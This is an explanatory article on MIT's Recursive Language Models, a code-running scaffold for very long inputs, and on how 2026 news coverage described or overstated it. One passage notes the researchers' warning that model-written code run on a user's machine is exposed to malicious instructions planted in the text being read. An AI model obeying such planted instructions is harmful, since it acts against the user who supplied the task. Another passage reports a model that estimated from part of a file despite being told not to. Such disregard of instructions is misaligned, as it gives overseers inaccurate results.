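# How the press and commentators received MIT's Recursive Language Models in 2026

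## What did the MIT researchers publish, and how does the method work?

Recursive Language Models (RLMs) are a way of running an existing language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on inputs far too long for it to read in one go. The input is stored in a programming session, and the model writes code to work through it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), posted on 31 December 2025, describes the method. All three work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Alex L. Zhang, the lead author, is a graduate student. Over the next four months, news sites, newsletters and columnists in several languages wrote about the method, and some described it as infinite memory or as the paradigm of the year. Whether such descriptions are accurate depends on fairly small details of the method, above all on which model call reads which part of the text.

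### Tokens, windows and context rot

A language model reads text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. For GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in many of the paper's experiments, that is 272,000 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 English words. If a text is longer than that, a person or program has to decide what to leave out.

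A model's answers tend to get worse as its input grows, even when the input fits well inside the context window. Researchers call this context rot. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on inputs of about 8,000 to 262,000 tokens, all short enough for its window, and found that the speed of the decline depends on the task. Finding one planted phrase in unrelated text stays easy at these lengths, because the amount of relevant text does not grow with the input. When the answer depends on nearly every line, GPT-5's answers get worse at much shorter lengths. Questions about pairs of lines cause trouble at even shorter lengths, since doubling the lines quadruples the pairs. The researchers hypothesize that a model's effective window depends on what it has to do with the text.

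Developers already train models for longer context windows. Stanford's *Recursive Language Models* (2026), a set of slides, explains that this is hard because long inputs are rare in training data, and supporting them natively means retraining and enlarging the model and curating new datasets. Zhang and colleagues still expect windows to keep growing. Their method leaves the model unchanged and borrows from data-processing systems, where "out-of-core" algorithms let a machine with a small, fast memory process a much larger dataset by fetching pieces as needed.

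### The method, step by step

A user submits a question and a long text. The harness is the program that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. It opens a Python REPL (read-eval-print loop), a session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between steps, and stores the whole text there as one variable.

Then the harness calls the root model with the question and, in place of the text, a description of the variable. According to Metavert's online reference page *Recursive Language Models*, the description contains the length of the text, a short piece of its beginning, and instructions for accessing the rest. The description stays the same size however long the text is.

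The root model responds with code. The harness runs the code and returns the printed output, truncating long output so that it can't fill the root model's context window. In the runs the researchers examined, the model usually began by printing a few lines to learn the format, then searched for keywords or split the text at line breaks or headings.

The session also contains a function that sends a piece of text to a language model and returns the reply. Each use of this function is a sub-call. Because it is an ordinary function, the root model can put it inside a loop, and a dozen lines of code can start hundreds of sub-calls. A sub-call starts with a clean slate: it receives only the words that the code puts into it. In the GPT-5 experiments the sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, which the authors found to be a good trade between ability and cost. The original paper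 used a recursion depth of one, so a sub-call was a plain model call that could neither run code nor start further calls. ("Recursive" promises a bit more than that.)

The replies go into variables, where normal code can count, sort or join them, and the root model sees only the parts it prints. To finish, the root model either writes out its answer or names a variable for the harness to return. Returning a variable is useful for long answers because it can hold far more text than a model can write in one reply. Zhang and colleagues saw models rely heavily on this option when a question asked for a long list of matching pairs.

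The root model relies partly on standing instructions, which tell it to use sub-calls as much as possible. They also describe sample strategies, such as cutting the text into chunks, asking the same question about each chunk, and combining the answers in one last call. The researchers used the same instructions for every task and left the model to choose a strategy for each text.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026) call their system a language model because, like an ordinary model, it takes in text and returns text. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the front page of their published code, defines a language model broadly, as any probabilistic mapping from text to text, and the whole system fits that definition. It is still a scaffold around an ordinary model, as Metavert puts it, and involves no new kind of neural network.

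### A worked example

The company, file and counts in the following example are invented, but the context window and the sizes of the larger sub-calls come from the researchers' set-up.

Suppose a company has a file of 20,000 customer messages, one per line, each about 300 characters long. A manager asks whether there are more complaints about delivery than about billing. The file has 6 million characters, or about 1.5 million tokens at four characters per token, which is five and a half times GPT-5's context window. The messages are unlabelled, so a model has to read every line. A keyword search would miscount the complaints because a customer can complain about a late parcel without using the word "delivery".

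The root model receives the manager's question, its standing instructions and a notice that a variable holds 6,000,000 characters of text. On its first turn it prints the first five lines, about 375 tokens, and has Python count the lines. On its second turn it writes a loop that sends the messages to 200 sub-calls in batches of 100. The loop tells each sub-call to label every message "delivery", "billing" or "other", and collects the labels in a list. Each sub-call receives a short instruction and 100 messages, about 7,500 tokens, but not the other 19,900 messages or the other sub-calls' replies. It receives the manager's question only if the code passes it on. On its third turn the root model has Python count the labels, which gives 6,214 for delivery and 5,877 for billing. On its fourth turn it answers that delivery complaints are more common.

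That comes to 204 model calls, four to the root model and 200 sub-calls. Together, the sub-calls read the entire file, while the root model read five of its messages, plus its own instructions and code. No call came close to filling its context window.

The answer could be wrong. Python will have counted the labels correctly, but the labels come from 200 separate sub-calls, and nobody has checked them. If the sub-calls put 169 billing complaints under "delivery", less than one per cent of the file, there are actually more billing complaints than delivery complaints.

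The root model also had to pick the batch size, and the choice changes the work a good deal:

| Messages per sub-call | Number of sub-calls | Tokens of text in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 7,500 |
| about 670 | 30 | 50,000 |
| about 1,670 | 12 | 125,000 |

The bottom row fills each sub-call to about 500,000 characters, the capacity mentioned in the paper's instructions to GPT-5. The row above it uses 200,000 characters, the amount recommended to Qwen3-Coder, the other model in the paper's main experiments. Bigger batches mean fewer calls, but they also bring back context rot inside the sub-call, because labelling 1,670 messages at once is the kind of task that models do worse on as the input grows.

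Real runs are messier. In one that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3-Coder had a list of 3,182 trivia questions and had to determine which of two types was more common. It first wrote a function that made one sub-call per line. Its later code counted in batches of 30 and covered only the first 1,000 questions, although it had been told not to estimate. The answer happened to be correct. An RLM can read every line of a long file, but whether it does depends on the root model.

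Some tasks don't require a model to read everything. In another run, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times its window. It had to identify the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The root model guessed likely search terms, including the names of regional dishes and a province in the Philippines, and used Python to search for them. A sub-call read the one document that looked promising and found a name. Two more sub-calls confirmed it, and the run ended with the right answer. Python searched the other documents too, but almost none of their text reached a model.

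### Compaction and retrieval

Compaction, an older and widely used way to handle long inputs, replaces earlier text with a summary once the context window fills up. This works as long as the details left out of the summary don't matter later. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for questions that require close access to many parts of a text. An RLM keeps the whole original text in a variable, so the root model can go back to any line.

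Retrieval searches a collection for relevant passages and gives the model only those. This works well for the festival question but does little for the manager's question, where every line is relevant. An RLM can also do retrieval, since it can write a keyword search, but it can equally write a loop that goes through everything, and it can change its approach after seeing the first results.

### From blog post to third version

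The idea first appeared in October 2025 as a blog post on Zhang's own website. The authors' *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* gives that month and credits the post with the idea and the initial experiments. ihower.tw, a page of reading notes in Chinese, links to a message by Zhang on X from 15 October. (Scientific American's *Alex L. Zhang*, a profile, puts the blog post in 2024, a year too early.)

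The paper of 31 December 2025 expanded the results. It tested two models, GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B, on four kinds of long-input task, with one level of sub-calls. The researchers used both models without further training and listed training a model specifically to act as an RLM as future work.

The revision of 28 January 2026 added RLM-Qwen3-8B, a version of the small, eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to work as an RLM. In the first version of the paper, they had reported that Qwen3-8B struggled in this role because it lacked coding ability. They trained it only to act as the root, which handles the text through code and decides when a sub-call is worth making. They reasoned that this was the hard part, since a sub-call is an ordinary request that an ordinary model can already handle.

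Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a much larger one, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The larger model worked as an RLM on 750 English tasks from a long-text benchmark, producing 2,250 recorded runs. The researchers discarded every run that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. They turned each remaining root turn into a training example, with the history so far as the input and the model's next move as the output, and dropped turns too long for the small model's window. They also corrected the larger model's mistakes: in 16% of turns it had misused the format for giving a final answer, and in 13% it had given the name of a variable instead of the answer. The training took 48 hours of computing time on an H100, a data-centre chip, which is very little by the field's standards. The trained model did 28.3% better on average than plain Qwen3-8B, according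 to the abstract that Metavert quotes. The researchers call it a small-scale exercise and expect that serious gains will need larger models and many more examples.

The third version, dated 11 May 2026, changed more. It tests recursion depths from zero, with no sub-calls, up to three. For the deeper settings, the root model gets a second function that starts a complete RLM with its own session and sub-calls. At the deepest permitted level, this function falls back to a plain model call. The third version also adds comparisons with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a test on problems that require long chains of reasoning but not necessarily long inputs. For that test, the researchers gave the root model a long hint with instructions to do no mathematics itself, hand every sub-problem to a sub-call, and check each answer before building on it.

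The researchers also added a small experiment in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts rather than from a teacher's recorded runs. They trained the model on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two hidden items to find, and every 50 steps they tested it on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens with eight hidden items.

These dates limit what each press article could cover. An article from the first weeks of January 2026 is based on the blog post or on a paper with no trained model. One from February may mention RLM-Qwen3-8B. Articles published before May could not include the deeper recursion or the comparison with Claude Code.

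### Limits that the authors name

Speed comes up repeatedly in the paper. Zhang and colleagues' program made its sub-calls one after another. In one of the printed runs, code that classified about 790 lines in eight batches took 77 seconds. At that pace, the 200 batches in the worked example would take about half an hour. The researchers treated this as an engineering problem, and release 0.1.3 of their software, from June 2026, can run sub-calls in parallel. Although they contrast their method with compaction, the release can also compact the root model's own history, because the record of code and printed output grows with every turn and has to fit in the model's context window.

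The first version of "Recursive Language Models" also describes its single level of recursion as a limit and calls for work on deeper layers. The May revision addresses deeper recursion, though its default depth is still one.

Other limits come from the models. Those that write poor code perform poorly as RLMs. Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes reached its output limit while still reasoning. With instructions written for GPT-5, which tends to make about ten sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder made thousands for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning. Models also occasionally mistake a plan for a conclusion and submit it as the final answer. On short inputs, the plain model does slightly better than the RLM, so the method is not worth using below some length.

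Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current models can manage the process badly. They saw models divide up texts only by simple methods, namely even chunks and keyword searches. In the worst run they print, Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users who met a certain condition. It labelled the lines through sub-calls, built the list in code and stored it in a variable, ready to return. It then started again and regenerated the answer five times. In the end it did not use the stored list, and the answer it wrote out instead was wrong.

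An RLM runs programs that a model has just written, by default on the user's own machine. In the software's documentation, the researchers consider this reasonable for simple benchmarking but advise against it for production use, where someone could plant malicious instructions in the text the model is reading. The software can instead run the programs on separate, isolated machines.

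## Who covered the work between January and April 2026, and what did they rely on?

The English-language press wrote about RLMs mainly in January 2026, with a smaller burst in late April. Most of the coverage came from trade sites and newsletters, whose writers worked from the paper. Ben Dickson, who covered RLMs for the technology news site VentureBeat, also interviewed Zhang. Several smaller sites appear to have reused Dickson's article.

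### The first half of January

Developers wrote about the work before journalists did. On 1 January, the day after the paper came out, the AI company Prime Intellect published a post calling Recursive Language Models the paradigm of 2026.

On 13 January the business-technology site eWeek ran *MIT Just Solved AI's Memory Problem (And It's Brilliantly Simple)* by Grant Harvey, lead writer of the newsletter The Neuron. According to an editor's note, the article first ran in The Neuron, which eWeek calls its sister publication. Harvey (2026) compared an ordinary model to someone trying to read a whole encyclopedia before answering a question, and an RLM to the same person with a searchable library and some research assistants.

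Harvey reported that RLMs handle inputs 100 times larger than a model's window at comparable cost, "because the model processes only relevant chunks". That explanation fits the festival question, where almost none of the text reached a model, but not a question like the manager's, where the sub-calls have to process every message. Harvey presented the method throughout as a better way to search and mentioned no limitations.

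InfoQ, a news site for software developers, also covered the paper in January, under the calmer headline *MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks* (2026). The article relies on the paper and Zhang's posts on X, with no interview. It quotes the researchers' admission that the best way of implementing RLMs "remains under-explored". It also quotes Zhang, who said the method should work because a model can ignore most of its input for some problems, and can often work more efficiently by looking at one part at a time. Zhang called the approach "bitter-lesson-pilled", a reference to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

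InfoQ got one finding nearly backwards. Its article says context rot is even more visible when a model has to find random facts in a long text, but Zhang and colleagues found that it is least severe when the task is to find a planted phrase.

### VentureBeat

The most detailed news report, Dickson's (2026) *MIT's new 'recursive' framework lets LLMs process 10 million tokens*, came out on 20 January and explained the method to readers who buy or build software for large companies. Dickson described how the method draws on out-of-core algorithms. In his main example, the root model writes a loop that finds the chapter boundaries in a book, then starts a sub-call to summarize each chapter. He wrote that a company could substitute the system for the model it already uses, because the system takes in text and returns text.

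Dickson gave more results than the other January writers, from three of the paper's benchmarks:

- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens. The RLM with GPT-5 scored 91.33%, an agent that summarizes as it goes scored 70.47%, and plain GPT-5 scored 0%.
- OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs of entries that meet some condition. The RLM scored 58% and plain GPT-5 scored 0.04%.
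- CodeQA asks questions about computer code. The RLM scored 62% and plain GPT-5 scored 24%.

Dickson did not distinguish between the causes of the two scores near zero. The collection of 6 million tokens was more than twenty times the size of GPT-5's window, so the plain model could not take it in. The OOLONG-Pairs texts behind the 0.04% were only about 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily, so only that second failure is about context rot.

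Dickson reported that RLMs often cost about the same as the alternatives or less, and on BrowseComp-Plus up to three times less than the summarizing agent. But he added that costs are "long-tailed": a typical run is cheap, but a few are very expensive because the model gets stuck in a loop or keeps checking an answer it already has. He also mentioned that Qwen3-Coder sometimes attempted thousands of sub-calls for simple tasks.

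Zhang's comments to VentureBeat were more restrained than most of the headlines. He said users would probably have to write their own guardrails for RLMs, though future models might learn to manage their own computing budgets. The method assumes that most complex tasks break down into smaller, local ones, and he called finding the right breakdown "non-trivial". He also said RLMs work alongside standard retrieval rather than replacing it.

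Zhang also addressed the obvious alternative, building larger context windows. He told VentureBeat that an "entropy argument" implies that the number of training examples must grow exponentially as the effective window gets longer. VentureBeat doesn't explain the argument, so readers can't check it from the article.

### TechTalks

Six days later the technology blog TechTalks published its own explanation, *Recursive Language Models* (2026). The headline is bolder, with a promise of "infinite context", but the text is mostly a sober description of the mechanism. The article compares the context window to a computer's working memory and the stored text to its hard drive.

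The free part of the article has no quotations from the researchers and no warning about runaway costs. Its main caveat is that an RLM needs a model that is good at reasoning or coding, and that a small one such as Llama 3 8B would probably struggle without extra training. This caveat was well judged, since two days later Zhang and colleagues posted the revision with RLM-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that they had trained for this reason.

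TechTalks also reported that the researchers planned to build RLMs into DSPy, a popular framework for writing programs that use language models. By 3 February, a blog post was recommending DSPy as the easiest way to use RLMs.

Dickson probably wrote both articles. A feed copy of the VentureBeat article carries his byline, and the TechTalks menu lists a page called "About Ben Dickson". Both articles use the hard-drive comparison and the example of searching for "Chapter 1", and both describe the root model as an "orchestrator" and the cheaper model as a "worker". TechTalks invites other people to write for it, so this isn't proof, but the two articles shouldn't count as independent assessments.

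### Articles that follow VentureBeat

Times of AI (2026), a news briefing, ran a short item on 22 January and credited both the researchers' technical report and VentureBeat. It claimed "near-perfect retrieval accuracy" on texts as long as several books, but the scores of 91% on BrowseComp-Plus and 58% on OOLONG-Pairs don't fit that description. The item also suggested genomic analysis as a use, which Dickson had not mentioned.

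Two other sites give no credit, but their texts suggest the same origin. TechVerda's *MIT's 'Recursive' LLMs Shatter Token Limits, Solving the Context Rot Problem* (27 January 2026) reports the same scores on the same three benchmarks. It also includes points that Zhang made in the interview: that RLMs suit long chat histories, that they work in tandem with retrieval, and that longer windows need exponentially more data. Dickson presented the last point as Zhang's argument, but TechVerda states it as fact and gives it as the reason larger windows have "proven inefficient".

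Dickson called the cheaper model that handles the sub-calls the "recursive language model", although the researchers use this name for the whole system. This odd usage also carried over to TechVerda and, in a shortened form, to Open Source For You's *RLMs From MIT Enable 10 Million Token Reasoning Without Retraining*, an undated article on a site about open-source software.

The coverage repeated the scores more fully than the warnings. TechVerda kept only half a sentence of warning, about "long-tailed" costs. Open Source For You reported the 91.33% score but left out the expensive runs, the loops and the guardrails. It presented the software as ready for use across large companies and did not mention anything that might go wrong.

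Other writers could have asked Zhang questions at the public online talk he gave on 23 January, which included an open discussion. The event page, alphaXiv's *Recursive Language Models w/ Alex Zhang* (2026), lists 614 attendees.

### February among developers

Developers kept writing about RLMs and building tools for them after the January articles. The Chinese reading notes on ihower.tw include a list of dated links about RLMs from October 2025 to late April 2026. Eight of the links date from 3 to 14 February, including the DSPy post, a version of the method for Claude Code, and essays on what RLMs might be good for. The list also includes a command-line tool from 22 January and a 27 January guide to building an RLM agent.

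None of its links leads to a news site. The links are one reader's selection, but they suggest that people who wanted to build with RLMs relied on the paper, the code and each other's posts, while the press mostly informed a different audience.

### The Batch

Computer scientist Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, covered the method in an unsigned article, *Context As An External Variable*, in its newsletter The Batch. Judging by the other news in the issue, *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, it came out around late March.

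The article explains the method step by step and draws on the January revision of the paper, so it could report on three models where Dickson had two. Its figures are also the most informative in the coverage, because they include the weak ones:

| Test | Model | As an RLM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 91.3% | 70.5% (summarizing agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 44.7% | 38.0% (summarizing agent) |
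| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 14% | 0% (plain model) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | GPT-5 | 58% | about 0% (plain model) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 5.2% | 0% (plain model) |

With Qwen3-Coder, the advantage over summarizing shrinks from about 21 percentage points to less than seven. *Context As An External Variable* also explains that plain GPT-5 failed on BrowseComp-Plus because the input was too long, and it gives a score of about 50% on OOLONG-Pairs at a million tokens. RLM performance drops by about eight points on this test, although Dickson had written that it "holds steady". That is still a very good result for a text more than thirty times as long.

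The article includes no interview and doesn't discuss cost, speed, or limitations. It also omits that the researchers had trained the small model, Qwen3-8B, for its role. A reader could easily conclude that the harness alone was enough, but the untrained model had struggled in it.

### A second wave in April

On 9 April, Zhang and Khattab returned to the subject with a new co-author in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026). They argued that existing models are badly underused, and that the next leap will come from models that can break up tasks and manage the parts themselves. Only one of the articles that followed two weeks later names its source, and that source is not this essay.

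gentic.news' *MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks* (2026), dated 23 April, is labelled as AI-generated and based on a post by an X account called @HowToAI_. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for retrieval combined with a model that writes the answer. The article opens by claiming that RLMs eliminate the need for it, three months after Zhang had told VentureBeat that they don't replace it. The headline's comparison with RAG has no RAG score behind it either. The only scores in the text are the familiar 58 and 0.04, and the 0.04 belongs to a plain model. Dividing one by the other gives the article its "1,450x improvement", a number that mostly reflects how close to zero the plain model was.

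Other errors come from not consulting the paper or the code. gentic.news says the sub-calls run in parallel, but the researchers' program at that point ran them one after another. It also says the code is not yet public, although Harvey, InfoQ and VentureBeat had all reported in January that it was. Yet the same page raises some fairly sensible doubts, warning that sub-calls may add delay, that the method may suit targeted search better than questions about a whole document, and that developers should wait for peer-reviewed results before giving up retrieval.

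The newsletter Ninzaverse covered the paper in the same days. Its account was livelier and in one respect more accurate, since it explained that the researchers had changed nothing inside GPT-5 and had "wrapped GPT-5 in a Python loop". But it muddled the problem by saying that GPT-5 invents dates and forgets the start of a document once the input passes 272,000 tokens. That is the size of GPT-5's context window, and context rot sets in well before that limit.

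### The articles in order of date

All the articles in this table are in English, so it shows only how the story spread in that language. If Dickson wrote the TechTalks article, five of the nine articles trace back to him.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Headline | Drew on | Limitation named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Harvey, eWeek, from The Neuron | "MIT Just Solved AI's Memory Problem (And It's Brilliantly Simple)" | Paper and code | None |
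| January | InfoQ | "MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks" | Paper and Zhang's posts on X | Best implementation still unknown |
| 20 January | VentureBeat | "MIT's new 'recursive' framework lets LLMs process 10 million tokens without context rot" | Paper and interview with Zhang | Some very expensive runs; users need guardrails |
| 22 January | Times of AI | Item in "Morning Briefing" | Paper and VentureBeat | None |
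| 26 January | TechTalks | "Recursive Language Models: A new framework for infinite context in LLMs" | Paper | Weaker models would struggle |
| 27 January | TechVerda | "MIT's 'Recursive' LLMs Shatter Token Limits, Solving the Context Rot Problem" | Apparently VentureBeat | Some expensive runs |
| Undated | Open Source For You | "RLMs From MIT Enable 10 Million Token Reasoning Without Retraining" | Apparently VentureBeat | None |
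| About late March | The Batch | "Context As An External Variable" | Revised paper | None |
| 23 April | gentic.news | "MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks" | A post on X | Delay; questions about a whole document |

### General news and Scientific American

Searches found no article about the paper from MIT's news office or any large general news organisation in these four months. The "press" that called the work a breakthrough was therefore, at least in English, the trade press and newsletters.

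Zhang gained wider recognition on 16 June, when Scientific American (2026) named him one of its Young American Scientists for "making artificial-intelligence recursive language models more efficient". The list was the magazine's first of its kind, and its editors used expert recommendations and data analysis to choose the 28 early-career researchers on it. The drugmaker Regeneron helped pay for the project, which the magazine describes as editorially independent.

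Deni Ellis Béchard spoke to Zhang for the Scientific American profile. Zhang explained context rot as what happens when a model that can do task A and task B separately does worse when it gets both at once. By then he was trying to turn RLMs from a proof of concept into trained systems, and exploring whether small models used this way could rival the largest ones. He expected new models to start having an effect within a year.

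## Does the method give AI "infinite memory"?

In the English coverage, the phrase "infinite memory" comes from the caption of the image at the top of Harvey's eWeek article of 13 January. The headline uses "memory" without "infinite", and the text argues nearly the opposite of both caption and headline. Harvey wrote that the fix is to "stop trying to remember everything". The Generative AI Newsletter likewise told readers that MIT had released a model that navigates data instead of memorizing it.

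Other writers described the method differently. TechTalks promised "infinite context" in its headline. "Context" is more accurate than "memory" because it refers to what a model has in front of it while it answers. InfoQ wrote of prompts up to 100 times longer than a plain model can handle. The Batch, in *Context As An External Variable*, wrote only that the researchers had "reduced" models' tendency to lose track of details.

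The researchers' wording is fairly bold too. Zhang and colleagues write of "arbitrarily long prompts" and want input and output to be "effectively unbounded". They say the system looks to its user like a language model without context limitations. These phrases describe their aim. They claim less when they report results, citing inputs "more than an order of magnitude" beyond the context window. The Stanford slides of May 2026 describe the aim more carefully, as "the illusion that LMs can handle infinite context". When the researchers write in their conclusion that the text becomes "a variable in memory", they mean the computer's memory.

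### What "memory" can mean

People use the word for at least three things that a language model might have, and an RLM changes only one of them.

Training gives a model its general knowledge. A model that can name the capital of France without looking it up is relying on billions of numbers that training adjusted. Running a model as an RLM leaves those numbers alone. After working through ten million tokens of someone's documents, GPT-5 is exactly the GPT-5 it was before, and knows nothing new. (The training of RLM-Qwen3-8B did change its numbers, but taught it nothing about any user's documents.)

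A system can also keep information between conversations. This is probably what most people expect from an AI with a good memory, and other developers work on it directly. The People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), in *给大模型装上“长效记忆”，这个开源让AI越用越会成长*, reported on MemT 1.0, a pair of models that a team in Shanghai released on 20 October. The team built a memory module into the neural network itself, next to the attention mechanism that relates the words of a text to each other. The module can store, update and selectively delete information, and it keeps what it stores after a conversation ends, so users no longer have to keep pasting in old chats. However, the team said it still has to work on long-term memory.

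An RLM has no such part. Zhang and colleagues call its REPL "persistent", but it persists only within a session, and their algorithm starts a new session for every question and returns only the answer. Suppose the manager with 20,000 customer messages comes back the next morning and asks which month had the most delivery complaints. The 20,000 labels from the day before are gone, and so is any record that someone asked about deliveries. The harness loads the file again, and the root model starts over.

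A developer can get around this by keeping the session open or saving the labels to disk. But then the developer has built the memory, and has to decide what to save, when to update it and how a later session will find it. Zhang and colleagues treat systems with an explicit memory hierarchy, including one for giving AI agents "scalable long-term memory", as separate from their own work. At least one group of developers made the same distinction. A January tutorial for the package rlm-toolkit on Habr (2026), a Russian site for programmers, defines RLMs in one chapter and covers memory in another, as a separate component called H-MEM.

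An RLM increases the amount of text a model can consult while it works on one answer. Every word stays available until the answer is done, unlike with a module that selectively forgets.

### How far "infinite" goes

If memory means only storing text, the limit has almost gone. A billion tokens of English is about four billion characters, which take up some four gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can hold that.

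The model still has to read every passage that the answer depends on. The instructions to GPT-5 allow for sub-calls of up to about 125,000 tokens, and at that size one pass through a billion tokens takes 8,000 calls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read 6 to 11 million tokens. At that rate, the input alone for one pass costs about $250. A second question in a new session, if it also depends on every line, costs another $250, because the model doesn't remember the text and has to read it again.

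Questions about pairs of messages can take far more work, since the manager's 20,000 messages form almost 200 million pairs. The root model can often avoid most of that work by having sub-calls label each message once and then using Python to match the labels. This doesn't help if a model has to judge every pair individually.

The root model's own window still fills up, turn by turn. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the root model gets at most *K*/*c* turns. For GPT-5, with 272,000 tokens and, say, 4,000 per turn, that is 68. This limits how often the root model can look at a result and change its plan, but not the amount of text, since each turn can start as many sub-calls as the code specifies. The researchers don't consider the limit fundamental, because the harness could move the root model's history into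 a variable as well, but they add that one usually wants to limit the number of turns anyway. In one of their training experiments, they stopped at 20.

The longest inputs tested in the paper, the BrowseComp-Plus collections, reach at most about 40 times GPT-5's window. The "100 times" that InfoQ and Harvey reported in January comes from the abstract of the paper's first version, which claimed up to two orders of magnitude, but 100 times GPT-5's window would be 27 million tokens. Each BrowseComp-Plus question also depends on only a handful of the 1,000 documents. On tasks where nearly every line matters, the researchers stopped at about one million tokens. They write in their introduction that models on long tasks must routinely process "tens if not hundreds of millions of tokens", and their longest test barely reaches the bottom of that range.

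Handling a million tokens of dense text is still not a poor result. But "infinite" describes how much text the method can store, and there is evidence that it can read that text only up to a certain length.

### Page 47, the hard drive and the human reader

Harvey opens with a reader who is asked about page 47 of a 300-page PDF. The reader flips to the right section and skims it rather than rereading the whole document. The example conveys the method's most important idea, that a text can stay outside the model until some part of it is needed.

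Harvey's 300-page document is an odd example of when to use an RLM. At 400 words a page, it comes to roughly 160,000 tokens, which fit in GPT-5's window, and finding one passage in a text of that size is the kind of task on which plain GPT-5's performance declines least. Unlike Harvey's reader, the root model hasn't read the document before and isn't given a page number, so it usually has to guess which words to search for. If the question is about all 300 pages, no single section will answer it.

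Harvey's other comparison, to a searchable library with research assistants, is more accurate because it involves more than one reader. But Harvey's assistants "fetch exactly what's needed", whereas in an RLM the code fetches passages and the sub-calls read them. A sub-call returns that model's judgement of a passage, and the root model may never see the passage itself.

The same gap limits a comparison on TechTalks, which likens the context window to a computer's working memory and the stored text to its hard drive. The comparison explains well how a small, fast store can serve a large, slow one. But when a computer moves data from its drive to working memory, the data arrive unchanged, under rules that don't depend on anyone's judgement. The root model selects what to bring in, and it can skip two thirds of a file, as Qwen3-Coder did with the trivia questions. A hard drive also keeps its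 contents when the power goes off, and in that respect the variable holding the text is more like working memory.

Human memory is the least helpful comparison. People forget the wording of what they read but remember the gist, often for years, and they recall things they weren't looking for. An RLM has access to every word during a session but keeps nothing afterward, and it finds only what its code searches for. A clerk who had read all 20,000 customer messages would probably remember the one about a parcel that caught fire. In the worked example, a sub-call would label that message "other". The root model would count the label but receive no information about the fire, even though a model had processed every message.

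*Long context needs recursion not bigger windows*, a note on Antoine Buteau's website, gives a literal description that isn't much longer than these images. The prompt becomes something the model can "inspect, slice, loop over, and recursively delegate".

### Memory as a selling point, before and after

An earlier method from MIT, StreamingLLM, had nearly the opposite strengths. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, and in February 2024 the university's news office presented it as a way to let chatbots converse all day without crashing. As a conversation grows, StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and discards those in between. It keeps the first few because models give them a great deal of attention regardless of their content, and the output gets much worse without them. With those tokens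 in place, models kept producing stable text through four million tokens and more.

A chatbot can talk all day without remembering the whole day. StreamingLLM can keep going indefinitely, but it has only a little of the text available, and the model can't recall words dropped from the middle of the conversation. An RLM has all of the text available, but only for the length of one answer.

On 3 December 2026 the technology site SiliconANGLE published an exclusive by Duncan Riley, *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. Riley (2026) compares the company's new model with "leading AI models". Of the three kinds of memory, "120 times" fits the context window best, because developers state its size in tokens, while there is no common unit for what a model learned in training or keeps between conversations. If the headline does refer to the window, a customer can give the model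 far more text at once, but will still have to check how well it answers when the window is nearly full and whether it keeps any of that text for the next conversation.

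## Does the method get past the context limit, and at what cost?

In late January, TechVerda ran a headline saying that RLMs "shatter" token limits. By March, the newsletter article *The End of the Context Window War* (2026) had gone further, calling the race for larger windows a costly answer to the wrong problem and claiming that RLMs let even small models process infinitely long documents without losing accuracy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used similar language about its own products in *Break the context window barrier with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a tutorial on building an RLM that it says can handle documents "with no upper bound on context size".

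Such claims confuse the context window, which limits how much text a model can take in, with context rot, which limits the quality of its answers. *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026), a February post on dbreunig.com, calls context rot the worse of the two because the model keeps answering as its accuracy falls, without giving an error message.

An RLM gets past the capacity limit by design, since the full text never has to enter a context window. Tests are needed to show whether it also avoids context rot, and at what cost.

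### The five tests

Zhang and colleagues picked tests in which the amount of relevant text grows at different rates as the input gets longer.

| Test | What the model has to do | Input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Find one phrase or number planted in unrelated text | 8,000 to 262,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer a question by combining facts from several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million |
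| CodeQA | Pick the right statement about a large body of computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million |
| OOLONG | Label nearly every line, then count or compare the labels | 131,000 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | List every pair of users who meet a condition | 32,000 |

S-NIAH ("single needle in a haystack") and OOLONG have 50 tasks each, BrowseComp-Plus has 150 and OOLONG-Pairs has 20. BrowseComp-Plus normally comes with 100,000 web documents. The researchers cut this to 1,000 per question, always including the documents needed for the answer.

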